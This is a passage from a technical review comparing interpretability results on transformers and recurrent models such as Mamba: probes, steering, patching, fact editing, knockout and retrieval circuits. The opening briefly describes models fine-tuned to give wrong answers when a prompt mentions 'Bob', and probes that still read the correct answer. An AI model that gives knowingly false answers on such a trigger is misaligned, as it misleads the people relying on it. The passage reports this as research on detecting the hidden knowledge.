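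*Probes* also worked on both architectures. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and the transformer BTLM-3B to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and incorrectly if it mentioned Bob. They trained probes to predict the correct answer on easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. Averaged over eleven tasks, the area under the curve (where chance is 0.5) was 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for BTLM with logistic regression, and 0.78 and 0.75 with a simple difference of means. In both models, the correct answer was still readable when the output was wrong. Detecting from the probe scores that a prompt mentioned Bob was slightly easier in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85, depending on the probe) than in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82).

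Steering worked less evenly. Paulo and colleagues tested seven behaviours with two-option questions and measured how much a steering vector changed the probability of the chosen behaviour. The largest change was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly changed in either model. Among the larger models, some effects were smaller in RWKV-v5 than in Llama-2, but RWKV-v5 responded more consistently as the vector's strength increased. Mamba and BTLM are the better-matched pair, but without other seeds it is unclear whether the 0.05 difference between their largest changes is meaningful.

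Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. In one example, Paulo and colleagues computed a state vector from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English", and added it once to RWKV-v5's state, just before the model's reply. The model then replied in French with a story about dogs. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every generated token, but here the state carried the change forward. Steering the state and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering either one alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changes to the residual stream also reach the state.

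None of this shows that the architectures share a mechanism. The tuned lens needs only successive layers that gradually improve a prediction, and a similar method had already worked on image classifiers. A probe can read the correct answer whether attention or a recurrent state combined the relevant facts. A steering vector changes the input to the remaining layers, so it can alter the output regardless of how those layers compute it. A tool's failure is also weak evidence that mechanisms differ, since tied embeddings alone can probably explain the logit lens's poor results in Mamba's early layers.

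## Causal experiments on small models trained for the comparison

Activation patching can test whether two architectures retrieve a fact by the same steps. Training small models from scratch takes so little compute that one experiment can include about 200 of them. Arora and colleagues trained such models on associative recall.

### Seven architectures and one intervention

Each text contained 32 key-value pairs, then a divider and one key to look up. The keys and values came from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The models trained on about 100,000 texts for 16 epochs, and the loss was computed only on the predicted answer.

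The comparison included four designs besides attention, Mamba and Based. DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the gradual fading of its state, H3 is an earlier state-space model, Hyena is built around long convolutions, and BaseConv uses only convolutions. All the models had two layers and the same backbone, which alternates a layer that mixes positions with a feed-forward network (MLP), except that Mamba has no separate MLP. Arora and colleagues trained each architecture at five widths, from 16 to 256 numbers per token vector, and tuned the learning rate for each.

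They then damaged the key in the text and, at the input to the second layer, restored one activation at a time from the undamaged run. As in the earlier example, recovery at the value indicates induction, and recovery at the query means that the first layer has already finished the lookup. Recovery at the key means that the second layer does the whole lookup.

The table gives the probability of the correct answer at width 256, in per cent:

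| Architecture | Intact text | Damaged key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

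Attention and Based recover completely at the value and nowhere else, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena recover at the query. The test is uninformative for BaseConv because damaging the key barely lowers its score. H3 never learned the task. Guessing among the 32 values in the text would be right about 3% of the time.

Attention reached 100% at width 32, where Mamba reached 74.4%. That Mamba model was an exception to the pattern because it recovered at the key (70.9%), so its second layer did the whole lookup. DeltaNet's score went from 85.3% to 55.5% and back to 84.8% as its width doubled twice. Width is unlikely to have caused this swing, and Arora and colleagues report only the best run at each width, not the spread between seeds, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

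Removing a layer supports the same interpretation without patching. At width 256, Mamba's accuracy was 96.25% with one layer and 91.25% with two, while one-layer attention and Based models failed. Mamba's procedure does not require the two layers that attention needs to perform induction.

### Inside the Mamba layer

To find out how Mamba does the lookup in one layer, Arora and colleagues trained versions of it with shorter convolutions. Mamba still succeeded with windows of three and two tokens, down from the default four. It failed with a window of one, which covers only the current token, and with no convolution. The Based model also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one.

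They then damaged the key again and restored only the short convolution's output, one position at a time. Ten of the trained Mamba models did the task well enough to test. In nine of them, restoring the first layer's convolution output at the *next* key, just after the value, recovered the answer. In the tenth, a width-32 model, restoring the second layer's output at the value recovered it. Because the convolution links keys to values and the recurrence retrieves the values, they called Mamba's procedure induction after all.

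The models' tendency to form the link at the next key may be a by-product of the default convolution window. Models with a window of two still learned the task, even though their convolution at the next key doesn't reach back to the earlier key. They could still form the link at the value, where the window covers both the key and the value.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found this arrangement in a one-layer Mamba with a two-token window, which they had simplified by removing the gate and the nonlinear functions. At each position, the convolution joins the current token to the previous one. The recurrence then writes the current token into the state under a compressed code for the previous token. After $N_f$ facts, the relevant part of the state is

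$$H = \sum_{n=1}^{N_f} v_n k_n^\top$$

where $k_n$ and $v_n$ are the compressed codes of the $n$th key and value. Multiplying $H$ by the code of the queried key returns its value, plus a little noise from every other fact, because the codes of different keys are not exactly perpendicular. Koren and colleagues derive the probability of a correct answer to a single query:

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

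Here $D$ is the model's width, $N$ the number of state entries per channel, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With $N = D = 64$ and $V = 1{,}024$, the formula gives recall that declines gradually as facts accumulate, from more than 99.9% for 16 facts to 97% for 64, 81% for 128 and 44% for 256.

The trained weights matched the predicted structure almost exactly. The lookup compared the query with the token before each stored value, and the output depended only on the values. When Koren and colleagues translated the state back into vocabulary terms, they found a table of the facts in the text. Removing the convolution eliminated recall. The association forms at the value's position, so the circuit meets even the strict definition of induction, though within one layer.

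The evidence for the complete, nonlinear Mamba is less direct. Its accuracy follows the same curve once a constant is fitted, but a different circuit with a similar storage limit might also produce that curve. The results at each size come from the best of several seeds, so the law describes how much a model can hold rather than what training usually achieves.

### Associative Treecall

In associative recall, each value directly follows its key, so a component that always looks one token back can link them. In ordinary language, the distance between the words to be linked varies. Arora and colleagues give the example of John having chicken and Mary having pork, followed by a question about who ate the chicken. "John" and "chicken" would be farther apart if the text said that John *decided to have* some chicken.

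Their second task, Associative Treecall, includes this variation. A random grammar generates each text by repeatedly expanding symbols into groups of up to five. The last token of each group is the parent of the others, so the text is a flattened tree. The model must give the parent of a queried token. In "a b", the parent of "a" is the next token, "b", but the grammar may insert a phrase between them and produce "a d e b", where the parent is three tokens away.

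Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task at every width. Patching gave broadly the same results as before. Attention and Based recovered at the value (here the parent), as did BaseConv, which had failed at associative recall. Mamba and the others recovered mostly at the query or the key (here the child).

Surprisingly, Mamba still learned the task when Arora and colleagues removed its convolution, scoring 93.4% at width 256, compared with 92.2% for Based and 89.7% for BaseConv. Restoring the activation at the value now recovered most of the answer, so this Mamba had learned two-layer induction like attention's.

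The equations show how it could do so. Without a convolution, what the first layer writes into its state at a given position depends only on the token there, so it cannot directly store a parent with its child as the label. But because the parent always comes after the child, the first layer's recurrence can carry the child's identity forward, over any number of tokens, and add it to the vector at the parent's position. The second layer can then use that label to look up the parent. In an attention model, the first layer adds the same label by attending from the parent back to the child.

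This explains why the two-layer solution is possible, but not why Mamba failed to learn it for associative recall, where the recurrence would have to carry the key only one step. Arora and colleagues expected variable distances to make a short convolution less suitable, but Treecall also has a vocabulary of 20 tokens instead of 8,192, and its models trained for twice as many epochs. Its grammar also makes some pairings more likely than others, so models still scored well above zero after the key was damaged. Training convolution-free Mamba on associative recall with 20 tokens would help to distinguish between these explanations.

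Learning induction did not guarantee better generalisation. When Arora and colleagues kept 20% of the possible query-answer pairs out of training, attention's accuracy at width 256 was 95.62% on pairs seen in training and 68.12% on new ones. H3 did better than Mamba on new pairs at three of the five widths, although it was much worse on pairs seen in training.

Whether Mamba appeared to use induction depended on the size of the component that the experimenters restored and on the task. A claim that two architectures use different mechanisms therefore has to specify both the level of the intervention and the task.

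### Whether Mamba needs its convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, reached a different conclusion about the convolution. They trained one-layer models on a version of recall with several queries per text, and searched a finer grid of learning rates than earlier work had used:

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
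| Attention with a short convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without the convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without the gate | 98% |

The attention results agree with the account so far. A convolution lets attention link key and value without using up a layer, and applying it to the key vectors or the value vectors alone was enough. But Mamba hardly got worse without its convolution, whereas in Arora and colleagues' experiments Mamba failed without it.

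Tuning could explain the conflict. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that attention works across a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba often scores near zero outside a narrow window, which a coarse search can miss. Several queries per text also provide more training signal than one. Okpekpe and Orvieto measured only accuracy, however, so it is unclear how their convolution-free Mamba links the tokens. It might link them by erasure. When the value arrives, its step size shrinks what the key has just written, and the amount of shrinkage could record which value it was.

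Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preliminary paper without peer review, tested the effect of tuning directly. They trained tiny one-layer models, with about 29,000 parameters and 1,024 numbers of state, to recall 32 pairs. They switched the convolution on and off while leaving the recurrence unchanged, using at least ten seeds at the shared learning rate and five for each tuned result:

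| Recurrent layer | Without convolution | With convolution | Without, tuned | With, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 | 0.870 | 0.999 |
| Mamba-2 (their own implementation) | 0.151 | 0.592 | 0.172 | – |

Tuning removed most of the convolution's advantage in Gated DeltaNet but almost none of it in Mamba-2. The version of Mamba-2 used in these experiments trains less well than the official one, which reached 0.955 after tuning but also includes the convolution.

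These results and Okpekpe and Orvieto's may both be right. Mamba-2 has a single decay factor per head, so a new token shrinks that head's entire state by the same proportion. The original Mamba can shrink different parts of the state by different amounts, which gives it more ways to record a value by erasing. Patching a convolution-free Mamba during recall would show whether it does this.

Boesch and Wee also changed the recurrence itself. In a layer based on RWKV-7, they switched off the term that removes old content stored under a key. Accuracy fell by 0.32 when the layer had no convolution but by only 0.03 when it had one. Comparing a recurrent layer without a convolution to a standard Mamba, which has one, may therefore mostly measure the effect of the convolution, which attention can use just as well.

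*From Markov to Laplace* trained models on random sequences in which each token depends on the previous $k$ tokens, so the models had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. A one-layer Mamba came very close to the best possible predictions, but it failed without its convolution, which needed a window of at least $k+1$ tokens. For $k=1$ that is two tokens, the same minimum as in associative recall.

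### Failures that better training removed

A model's failure on a task is weak evidence of an architectural limit if the same model can learn the task under different training. Boesch and Wee put four pairs at the start of a text, then irrelevant tokens, then the query. Two-layer recurrent models stayed at chance, about 2%, even when the text was only 64 tokens long, while attention scored 100%. Too little memory can't be the reason, because one of these recurrent designs had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly with a single layer.

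They then varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, and tested at the longest distance. A bidirectional Gated DeltaNet with a convolution now exceeded 80% accuracy with seven of ten seeds. With a fixed distance and more queries per text, it did so with only one. When they combined the extra queries with varied distances, a left-to-right Gated DeltaNet succeeded with five of ten seeds and attention with rotary position encoding with six, so a single run of each could have put either architecture ahead.

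Matching parameter counts can also mislead if it forces a model into an unsuitable shape. On a string-copying task, Okpekpe and Orvieto compared two Mamba models with 150 million parameters each. The one with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 scored 16%, while the one with 12 layers and a width of 1,408 scored 100%, as did a transformer of the same size. Jelassi and colleagues' finding that Mamba needs about a hundred times as many examples as a transformer to learn copying may therefore depend partly on the model's shape and learning rate. This does not affect their proof that a model with a fixed-size state must eventually fail at copying.

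### What the convolution makes harder

The convolution helps Mamba with recall, but it may also make Mamba poor at recognising that two sequences contain the same tokens in a different order. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* that this happens because the convolution multiplies each position in its window by a different weight. The recurrence receives only the resulting blend of tokens, which is different for 1234 and 4321.

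In the composite-function task, each text has eight tokens, including a number called the key and two instruction tokens straight after it. Instruction 1 adds 5 to the key, instruction 2 adds 1, instruction 3 subtracts 2 and instruction 4 subtracts 8. The pair "3 4" is an exception, because it subtracts 6 in the training data instead of 10. The pair "4 3" never appears in training, so the model's answer to it shows which rule the model has learned. With a key of 50, the answer is 40 if the model applies the instructions one after the other and 44 if it treats "4 3" as equivalent to "3 4".

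When Chen and colleagues started training from small weights, Mamba mostly followed the first rule, at nearly every depth they tried. To find out how it produced its answers, they first set to zero all the implicit attention weights through which the recurrence could pass information from the key and instructions to later tokens. The outputs hardly changed. Then they took the convolution's outputs for the later tokens from a text with "4 3" and inserted them into the model's runs on otherwise identical texts with other instructions. Nearly all the answers changed to the one for "4 3". They tested 480 texts for each pair of instructions.

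This is good evidence that the convolution carried the information on this task, but the task hardly needed the recurrence. Each layer's convolution window reaches three tokens back, so three layers cover all eight tokens without any recurrence. The result does not show that Mamba makes little use of its recurrence when the relevant tokens are further away.

Changing the convolution gave stronger evidence about token order. When Chen and colleagues set all of its weights to 1, so that order within the window no longer mattered, a five-layer Mamba switched to treating "4 3" like "3 4". They also added a convolution to a transformer and concluded that it then behaved more like Mamba, but they describe inconsistently which rule the transformer followed.

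Their other task requires a model to match a sequence with its reverse. A text lists five of the six possible orderings of three numbers, such as 28, 92 and 37. After filler, one of the five appears backwards, and the model must identify the original's position in the list. The filler is long enough that the convolutions alone cannot reach the list. In four of the five cases, the reversed sequence is also on the list, so a model that looks for an exact match will often find the wrong entry.

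Chen and colleagues gave the models the same width, activation function, number of layers and number of heads, and a similar number of parameters. Mamba reached 100% on the training texts but did no better than guessing on new ones, while a two-layer transformer solved them. Mamba also succeeded once they added position encoding and a connection that carries the tokens around the convolution, so its recurrence can evidently match reversed sequences if it receives the separate tokens. But they made both changes at once and report that position encoding matters considerably here, so the convolution may be only part of the problem.

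### From small models to language models

These experiments are most reliable as evidence of what an architecture can do. One Mamba layer can recall a value by induction, and two layers can do so without a convolution. Training larger models on text would not invalidate either result. The experiments are less reliable as evidence of which solution a model tends to learn, because that changed with the task, the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights.

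The location of recall may also change in models with many more layers. Even in Arora and colleagues' three-layer Mamba models, recall usually happened in the first layer but sometimes in the last. Language models are also trained to predict every token, not only the answer, and their training text contains clues from grammar and meaning that random pairs lack.

The tasks also provide little evidence about how models use distant context. Thirty-two pairs take up only 64 tokens, and the sequences in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* were 8 to about 40 tokens long. A procedure that works at this range could fail over thousands of tokens because the state decays, or because a model trained on long texts has learned to store other things.

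Some results have parallels in larger models, but the evidence so far concerns behaviour. Koren and colleagues tested pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters and found that recall fell as the number of facts grew, with the largest state retaining the most. This fits their storage law but doesn't show that the models use the same circuit. Boesch and Wee converted transformers into recurrent models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and report that gradually increasing the distance also taught these models retrieval. But every model that succeeded fell to chance on tokens outside the range used in that training, so the lookup may work only for the symbols the model was trained on.

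## Causal experiments on pretrained transformers, Mamba and other recurrent models

The small models learned recall from random pairs, and models trained on ordinary text may recall information differently. Researchers have therefore intervened on pretrained models while the models repeated a pair of tokens, recalled a fact from training or searched the prompt for an answer.

### Induction in Mamba-130M

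Besides matching features between Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba-130M performs induction. They gave it random sequences in which a pair of tokens, A and B, appears once and A recurs 8 to 128 tokens later, so the model should predict B. Their method, path patching, replaces an activation with one from a run on a changed text and lets the effect spread only along chosen routes. They used 128 sequences per condition and measured the average change in B's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Layers run from 0 to 23, and the ranges cover the five distances they tested:

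| Activation replaced | Token changed | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17's state, just before the second A | B | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Layer 20's state, just before the second A | B | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Input to layer 17's recurrence, at A or B | B | about 0 |
| Input to layer 17's recurrence, one position after B | B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution, at B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
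| Input to layer 17's convolution, at A | A | −8.3 to −11.4 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution, at B | A | −1.5 to +0.7 |

If the other logits stay the same, lowering B's logit by 8 divides its odds by about 3,000. The table therefore shows that A and B enter layer 17 at their own positions, the short convolution combines them at the token after B, and the recurrence writes the result into the state. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from the state.

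Wang and colleagues call the delay of one position the off-by-one pattern. The delay isn't necessary, because the four-token window at B already covers both A and B. They found the same delay in a second task, where the model reads that Brandon and Mark went to the hospital and has to complete "Mark gave a computer to" with "Brandon". Each name entered the state at the token after it. Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba does this. Arora and colleagues' small Mamba models mostly linked a key to its value at the next key, also one position late, so the pattern can arise without training on natural text.

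Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba implements the same induction algorithm as transformers. However, they took the transformer circuit from earlier research and did not repeat their experiment on Pythia. They acknowledge that they did not quantify how similar the two circuits are.

The last row of the table helps reconcile this conclusion with the finding that small Mamba models associate and retrieve within one layer. If Mamba-130M used the transformer's two-layer version, B's position would already hold A's identity before layer 17, and replacing the activation there would sharply lower the logit. The replacement barely lowers it, so the pretrained model, like the small ones, both forms the association and retrieves it within a single layer.

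The two accounts therefore describe the same steps at different levels. Between layers, the answer simply appears at the second A, but inside the layer, association and retrieval are separate stages.

The circuit may include more than layer 17. At distances of 64 and 128 tokens, replacing layer 12's state lowered B's logit by about 2, more than replacing layer 20's did, so another route may matter more as the distance grows. Even 128 tokens is a short distance for testing claims about distant context.

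### Where a fact emerges

To complete "Michael Jordan professionally played", a model has to recall "basketball" from its weights. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied this kind of recall in Mamba-2.8B and compared it with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size that also learned from the Pile. They ran each prompt once with the original subject and once with another, such as Pelé, then restored single activations from the first run in the second. Their measure is the indirect effect:

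$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{changed}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{changed}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the original answer. If "basketball" has a probability of 0.60 with Jordan, 0.02 with Pelé and 0.31 after the restoration, the indirect effect is 0.5.

In tests on 400 facts of six kinds, such as capitals and company headquarters, restoring a vector in Mamba had a strong effect at two places. These were the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt, in the later layers. At the end of the prompt, the effect was almost zero up to layer 46 of 64 and then jumped to 1. A strong effect there is unavoidable, because the model's answer is computed from that position. The effect at the subject is more informative, and it matches what Meng and colleagues (2022) found in GPT models. Pythia showed the same division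 between earlier and later layers, though less sharply.

The components differ more. In Pythia, the outputs of the feed-forward networks matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, no component matters only at the subject, though the gate comes closest, with a very weak effect. The recurrence's output matters only at the end, much as attention's output does in GPT models. Sharma and colleagues restored these outputs ten layers at a time, about a sixth of Mamba's layers but almost a third of Pythia's 32, so the sizes of the component effects aren't directly comparable.

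Sharma and colleagues also edited facts with ROME (rank-one model editing), a method from transformer research. It treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that maps key vectors to value vectors, and adds a matrix $\Delta$ of rank one so that

$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*$$

Here $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the subject's last token, and $v_*$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer. They tested this on 2,000 facts from the CounterFact dataset and scored each edit on whether it worked, whether it still worked when the prompt was reworded, and whether it left related facts alone. Edits to any of three matrices in a Mamba block scored well over a range of early and middle layers. Editing the block's final projection, which writes the block's output to the residual stream, gave the best results.

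However, successful editing is weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. As Sharma and colleagues point out, Hase and colleagues had already found that the best places to edit a transformer are not necessarily those that patching identifies.

They also tested how simple the step from subject to answer is. For each of 26 relations, they replaced the model's computation with a single linear function plus a constant, estimated from five examples. The replacement gave the correct answer for more than half of the facts in 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It worked poorly in both models for relations with many possible answers. These results show no sign of an architectural difference on this measure.

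### Blocking information without attention heads

Geva and colleagues (2023) traced facts through transformers with attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another. The experimenter sets the attention score for that pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the attention weight becomes zero. Mamba has no such score, but an experimenter can compute its implicit attention weights and set one to zero.

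Sharma and colleagues tried a version of this, but in early trials Mamba could often still use the token they had tried to block. The short convolution copies each token into the recurrence's inputs at the next three positions, so cutting the link from the token's own position leaves three other routes. The activation function after the convolution makes these copies hard to subtract exactly. The researchers therefore replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average input, which cuts the token off from every later position in that layer. This prevents leaks but can't isolate the path to the last token, because the positions in between also lose the information.

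Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, used the simpler method and argue that it works well enough to reproduce patterns known from transformers. They tested versions of Mamba and Mamba-2 with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the separately trained Falcon-Mamba-7B, and GPT-2 models with 355 million to 1.5 billion. The main comparison used 672 CounterFact facts that all the models predicted correctly. They blocked paths to the last token in nine consecutive layers at a time:

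| Path to the last token | GPT-2 | Original Mamba and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | important in later-middle layers | important in later-middle layers | important in later-middle layers |
| From the words that state the relation | important in the earliest layers | important only in later layers | important only in later layers |
| From the first token | important | little effect | little effect |
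| From the last token itself | little effect | large effect in the last layers | little effect |

The path from the subject is the best-supported similarity. Endy and colleagues found it at roughly 70% of the models' depth. Using a different method, Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the subject in layers 43 to 48 of Mamba-2.8B (67% to 75% of its depth) lowered the correct answer's probability. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a shared flaw is unlikely to explain the agreement.

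Mamba's convolution makes the other paths harder to compare. In "Beats Music is owned by", if each word is one token, the convolution mixes some of "Music" into the recurrence's inputs at "is", "owned" and "by". Blocking these relation words in Mamba may therefore also block part of the subject. Blocking them in a transformer's attention layer has no such side effect in that layer. Some of Mamba's apparent dependence on relation words could therefore be dependence on the subject.

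When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's effect on itself in the last nine layers of the original Mamba, the correct answer's probability rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain why. Removing information would not normally make an uncertain model almost certain of the right answer, so the intervention may have pushed the activations outside their usual range. Blocking this path also removes information about earlier tokens, because the input at the last position mixes the last four tokens.

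The difference at the first token probably comes from the architecture. A transformer's attention weights must sum to one, and it often puts spare weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Mamba's implicit attention weights don't have to sum to one, so it has no spare weight to place. GPT-2 and the Mamba models also had different training data, but nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models that Endy and colleagues tested depended on the first token too.

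Endy and colleagues then divided Mamba's channels into thirds by how fast their states decay. Blocking the path from the subject to the last token in only the slowest third had almost the same effect as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fastest third had little or no effect. This is causal support for Ye and colleagues' view that a subset of slowly decaying channels carries information between distant tokens. But the prompts are only a sentence long, so the experiment doesn't show that the same channels carry facts over thousands of tokens.

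### Gather and aggregate

To answer a multiple-choice question from the exam benchmark MMLU, a model has to decide which option is right and output its letter, which requires more than copying the token after a match. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes a two-stage mechanism for this. A gather head collects the tokens of each option into one vector at the line break that ends the option. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these vectors and gives most weight to the one for the right option.

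Bick and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with two recurrent models. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba design. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model that learned by distillation, which means that it trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. To isolate the mechanism in Llama, they removed the last 14 of its 32 layers, then removed all but one head from each of the last two remaining layers:

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Average on six knowledge tests |
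|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

The cut-down model had lost much of its knowledge, since the complete model averages 68.5% on the same tests. But with both heads, the cut-down model still scored close to the complete model's 68.1% on MMLU. Without either head, it scored at chance, which is 25%.

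A single head matters less in the complete model, where other heads can partly replace it. Bick and colleagues tested the complete Llama on looking up a key in a list of 20 pairs. Its accuracy was 85.6%, which fell to 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

They found the same two stages in both recurrent models. To check that the chosen heads worked this way, they masked the heads' implicit attention so that gather heads could combine tokens only within an option and aggregate heads could read only the summaries. They report that MMLU accuracy did not drop.

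Falcon-Mamba is stronger evidence than Llamba that different architectures develop this mechanism independently. Llamba has its heads in the same two layers as Llama, but it was trained to imitate Llama, so their placement may result from that training.

This result appears to contradict the small-model experiments, in which Mamba performed the whole task in one layer. Bick and colleagues suggest that shallow models trained on synthetic tasks may learn mechanisms that don't carry over to language models. The tasks also differ. An answer option, unlike a key and its value, often doesn't fit inside a four-token convolution window, so a separate layer may have to summarise it first. Mamba-130M, a pretrained language model, still performs simple induction within one layer.

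### How much the mechanism differs between families

Bick and colleagues argue that the recurrent models implement the aggregate stage less well. These models' implicit attention is smoother and puts weight on both the summaries and the tokens next to them. In the cut-down models, Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its MMLU score, Llamba needed two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

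These counts depend on how a head is defined. In Falcon-Mamba, a head is a single channel, which outputs one number per position, while a head in Llama-3.1-8B outputs 128. By output size, four channels are a much smaller part of the model than one Llama head. The counts show that a few components implement the mechanism in every model, but they are poor evidence that the mechanism is more spread out in Mamba.

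Bick and colleagues also switched off heads in complete models, starting from those that mattered most for looking up keys in a list. The last column below subtracts the 25% that guessing would give:

| Model | MMLU, intact | 10 heads off | 20 heads off | 30 heads off | Share of above-chance score lost at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 60.3% | 53.1% | 32.2% | 29.9% | 86% |
| Llama, 8B | 68.1% | 61.9% | 38.1% | 38.7% | 68% |
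| Llamba, 3B | 52.5% | 42.6% | 41.3% | 41.2% | 41% |
| Llamba, 8B | 60.7% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 7% |

Scores on the knowledge tests fell by at most 6% of their original values. Bick and colleagues interpret Llamba-8B's slow decline as redundancy, with the function spread across many weak heads. The smaller Llamba fits this less well, since removing its first ten heads lowered its score by 9.9 points, more than the 7.2 that Llama-3B lost. Llamba-8B's heads also mattered more on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where perplexity rose by 82%. The evidence for redundancy in recurrent models therefore comes mainly from one model on one benchmark.

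A replacement experiment gives better evidence about the aggregate stage. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Llamba-type model separately to reproduce the output of the matching Llama layer, then assembled the layers without further training. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, against Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. They then put Llama's layers back one at a time. Most had little effect or made things worse, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Restoring one head in that layer raised it to 44%, and a second head accounted for the rest of the gain.

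The Mamba-2 version of layer 17 had therefore failed to learn something that attention does there. Training the layers together evidently allows the model to compensate, since the published Llamba-8B, whose layers were also trained together, scores 60.7%.

### When the question comes first

The usual explanation for Mamba's poor retrieval is that its state is too small. *Beyond State Capacity* tests this on two Mamba-2 models by putting the question before a phone book, so the model is given the name to look up before it reads the entries. In the larger model, an 8-billion-parameter one from Waleffe and colleagues, each layer's state holds more than a million values, while a ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information. Its accuracy still fell as the phone book grew from 20 to 200 entries. Codestral-Mamba, which has 7.3 billion parameters and further training on code and instructions,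 showed similar trends on phone books of up to 500 entries.

The experimenters then intervened on the target entry. They changed Mamba's step sizes, which control writing and erasing, only at the ten digits of the number, in every layer, using 500 prompts:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Put the word "target" before the entry | accuracy on long phone books more than doubled in the 8B model |
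| Leave the text unmarked, but use step sizes from the marked version | accuracy rose almost to the marked level |
| Mark the text, but use step sizes from the unmarked version | accuracy fell to the unmarked level |
| Multiply the unmarked step sizes by a constant above 1 | accuracy became nearly perfect |
| Multiply them by a constant below 1 | accuracy fell sharply, to near zero at the extreme |

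Stronger writing at ten tokens makes retrieval almost perfect without enlarging the state, so the state's size is not the limit here. The 8B model evidently has room for the number and can read it out at the end, but it doesn't write the number strongly enough in the unmarked text. None of the other interventions enlarges the state either.

The paper's explanation is that Mamba identifies the requested entry too late. Each layer computes its step sizes from the current token's vector, so they can reflect that an entry is the requested one only if the vector already contains that information. A linear probe could distinguish the requested entry from the others after one or two layers when the marker was present, but without the marker its accuracy levelled off only after almost ten. Probes on the step sizes lagged several layers behind that. When the experimenters replaced step sizes in more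 and more layers, starting from the first, the gains came mostly in the early and middle layers. In some of those layers, the token's vector contained the information but the step size did not yet reflect it.

The evidence that weak writing causes the failure is stronger than the evidence that lateness causes the weak writing, because the interventions establish the first point directly, while the second depends partly on probes. The paper does not determine whether the delay comes from Mamba's design or its training. Jelassi and colleagues' results suggest that training is at least partly responsible, because their small Mamba models learned to look up text perfectly when the key came first.

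It is also unclear how far the delay is specific to Mamba, because the experiments did not include a transformer. A transformer may need just as many layers to recognise the target entry. But the prompt repeats the question after the phone book, so a transformer can use attention to look up the number then, even if nothing marked it as important earlier, whereas Mamba has to select what to keep in its state as it processes the phone book.

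The capacity limit still applies when the question comes last and the model has to store every entry. Even with the marker, accuracy declined somewhat as the phone book grew.

Bick and colleagues locate Mamba's weakness at the end of the prompt, where the aggregate head reads from the state, while *Beyond State Capacity* locates it where the model writes tokens into the state. These explanations may describe the same problem, because an earlier token's implicit attention weight depends both on how strongly that token was written and on how the last position reads. If Mamba writes relevant and irrelevant tokens with similar strength, an aggregate head will look unfocused even if its reading step works well. One could test this by increasing the step sizes at the correct option's summary in an MMLU prompt and checking whether the head's attention sharpens.

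### Whether patching a state is like patching a head

Many of these comparisons assume that interventions on the two architectures are equivalent. An attention head's output at one position goes only to that position, so if an experimenter replaces it, later positions can still attend to the original tokens. A recurrent state contains everything its layer has kept from the past, so replacing it replaces the layer's whole memory, which every later position in that layer depends on.

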